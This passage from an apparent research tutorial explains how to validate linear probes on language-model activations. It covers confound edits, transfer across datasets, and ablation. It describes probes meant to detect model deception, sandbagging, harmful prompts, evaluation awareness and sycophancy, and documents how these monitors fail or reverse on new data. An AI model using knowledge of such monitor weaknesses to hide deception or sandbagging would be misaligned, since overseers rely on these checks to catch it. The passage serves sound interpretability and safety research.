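Klein's edits changed only the confound, while Wang and colleagues did the reverse by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three models had classified 98.6–100% of the original test data correctly, but they flagged 63–92% of the harmless rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of the texts as harmless.

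These rewrites make a good third curve. It should lie on top of the benign curve if the probe tracks harm, and on top of the malicious curve if the probe tracks phrasing. Wang and colleagues' results suggest it would fall roughly on the malicious curve. The test doesn't require labels for phrasing, but it does require someone who can remove the concept from a text without changing the rest.

### Changing the dataset

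All of these tests check for a confound that someone already suspects. But scoring a different dataset with the same probe can reveal a confound nobody thought of, provided the new dataset doesn't share it.

Probes can easily score high on the dataset they were trained on, but transfer to other datasets is much harder. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested deception probes on the same dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A 2026 test trained deception probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset. When each probe was scored on the two datasets it had not seen, the average AUROC was 0.468 over the 30 combinations of model, training set and test set.

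That average looks like chance even though the individual results don't. Eleven of the 30 were below 0.5. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging got between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, with standard errors below 0.02, so they reliably scored the deceptive answers lower than the honest ones.

An overlap value would hide the fact that the probe ranks the classes in reverse, which an AUROC below 0.5 shows. Under the equal-variance normal assumption, AUROCs of 0.157 and 0.273 correspond to overlaps of 0.48 and 0.67. A researcher who expected a failed probe to give an overlap near 1 might report these values as partial transfer.

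The cause of the reversal is unknown. The role-play data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so format is an obvious candidate. A 70-billion-parameter model had written all the responses and the five small models only read them, so the probes' failure was in recognising another model's deception, which may be a different task from detecting a model's own.

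Probes for properties other than deception can also reverse. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the researchers set the direction of the probe's score on two other benchmarks before testing it on MASK. There, the score averaged over all prompt tokens had an AUROC of about 0.3 for Nemotron3-49B.

#### Lost ranking or a shifted cut-off?

Accuracy often falls on new data just because all the scores have shifted. Tsatsos set cut-offs that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but they caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes still ranked the OR-Bench prompts with some success, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, but the cut-offs were too high.

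Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so their most extreme transfer results are hard to interpret. One probe on Gemma-3-27B was 99.4% accurate on its own data. On new datasets, it flagged 10% of ordinary instructions and none of the 200 or so harmful prompts in HarmBench. The probe might no longer rank harmful prompts above ordinary ones. Alternatively, the harmful prompts might all have scored just below the cut-off but above most of the ordinary ones, in which case AUROC could be as high as 0.9. Density curves of the scores on the new datasets would show which of these happened.

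#### What transfer proves

Transfer to a new dataset tests a probe only for confounds that differ between the datasets. If role-play accompanies deception in both, a probe that detects role-play will also transfer well. The most useful new dataset is therefore one in which the main suspected confound is absent or its correlation with the label is reversed.

A probe's failure to transfer between datasets is also ambiguous. The two datasets may define deception differently, or the network may represent different forms of deception in different directions, as the varied results of Natarajan and colleagues' 16 probes suggest. A probe that detects insider trading but misses sandbagging may be valid for something narrower than "deception", in which case the plot's label should be narrower too.

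### Ablation: does the network use the direction?

Baselines and new data concern what the score tracks, not whether the network relies on the probe's direction. Ablation tests reliance by removing the part of an activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) · w

For the invented three-number activation h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0), w·h is 2.5 and w·w is 1.8. Subtracting 2.5/1.8 = 1.39 times w from h gives h′ = (0.89, −0.44, −0.89). Then w·h′ is 0, so the probe's logit equals its constant, −1.5.

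After the ablation, the probe output is −1.5 for every text, so both density curves collapse into a single spike. The arithmetic guarantees this spike, so the effect of the ablation has to be measured by whether the model still lies, refuses or flatters as often as before.

Steering along w is a weaker test of reliance than removing w, because a large enough push along a direction the model does not normally use can still change its behaviour. In one 2026 experiment, a logistic regression direction for sycophancy in a Llama-3 model detected the behaviour and could steer it, but removing the direction had no measurable effect. Removing the difference-of-means direction from the same model did reduce sycophancy. For refusal in Gemma-2, removing the logistic regression direction reduced the behaviour, while removing the difference-of-means direction raised the refusal rate by three points. Neither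 method of fitting a probe reliably found a direction that the model depended on.

Both kinds of intervention need random directions of the same size as a control, since any disturbance can change a model's output. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, steering between reasoning types corrected 40% of previously wrong answers, while random directions corrected 32% (p = 0.286). The test had at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest real effect.

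A failed ablation is weak evidence that the network ignores the information, because later layers may rebuild it from other directions. A successful ablation does not solve the confound problem. A direction can also influence what a model says without tracking it well. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering along the probe's direction made models talk more about being tested, but the probe's score on a prompt correlated at below 0.19 with how much the model talked about it unprompted, which is about what random directions gave. Ablation is unnecessary for someone who only wants a detector.

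### An order of work

The cheap tests come first in this procedure, and several of them can end it.

1. **Write down the concept and its rivals.** Define what counts as a positive example, list the likely confounds, and check how often each agrees with the label. If one always agrees, collect conflict examples before training anything.
2. **Split by origin.** Keep paired versions, paraphrases and texts from the same template on one side of the split. Choose the layer and settings on validation data.
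3. **Draw the held-out curves.** Report AUROC and the class means beside the overlap. If the overlap is large, check the labels, layer and sample size first.
4. **Shuffle the labels and rerun the whole pipeline.** Use at least 200 shuffles, and preserve any pairing. If the real overlap falls inside the shuffled range, stop.
5. **Project onto 1,000 random directions.** Give the range of the middle 95%, and repeat with directions that follow the covariance of the activations. If the range is wide, the dataset is too easy for a small overlap to mean much.
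6. **Train a text-only classifier on the same split.** If it matches the probe, find test examples whose words don't give the label away.
7. **Split the curves by each suspected confound.** Compute AUROC on the conflict examples separately, and check their labels by hand.
8. **Edit the texts.** Change the confound and keep the concept, then do the reverse. Plot both sets of edited texts as extra curves, along with harmless rewordings to show how far the scores move for no reason.
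9. **Freeze the probe and change the dataset.** Keep the weights, the sign and the cut-off. Use at least one dataset in which the main confound is absent or reversed, and report every pair of training and test sets instead of the average.
10. **Ablate the direction if the claim is about the network.** Measure behaviour, not probe scores, and compare the change with that from random directions.
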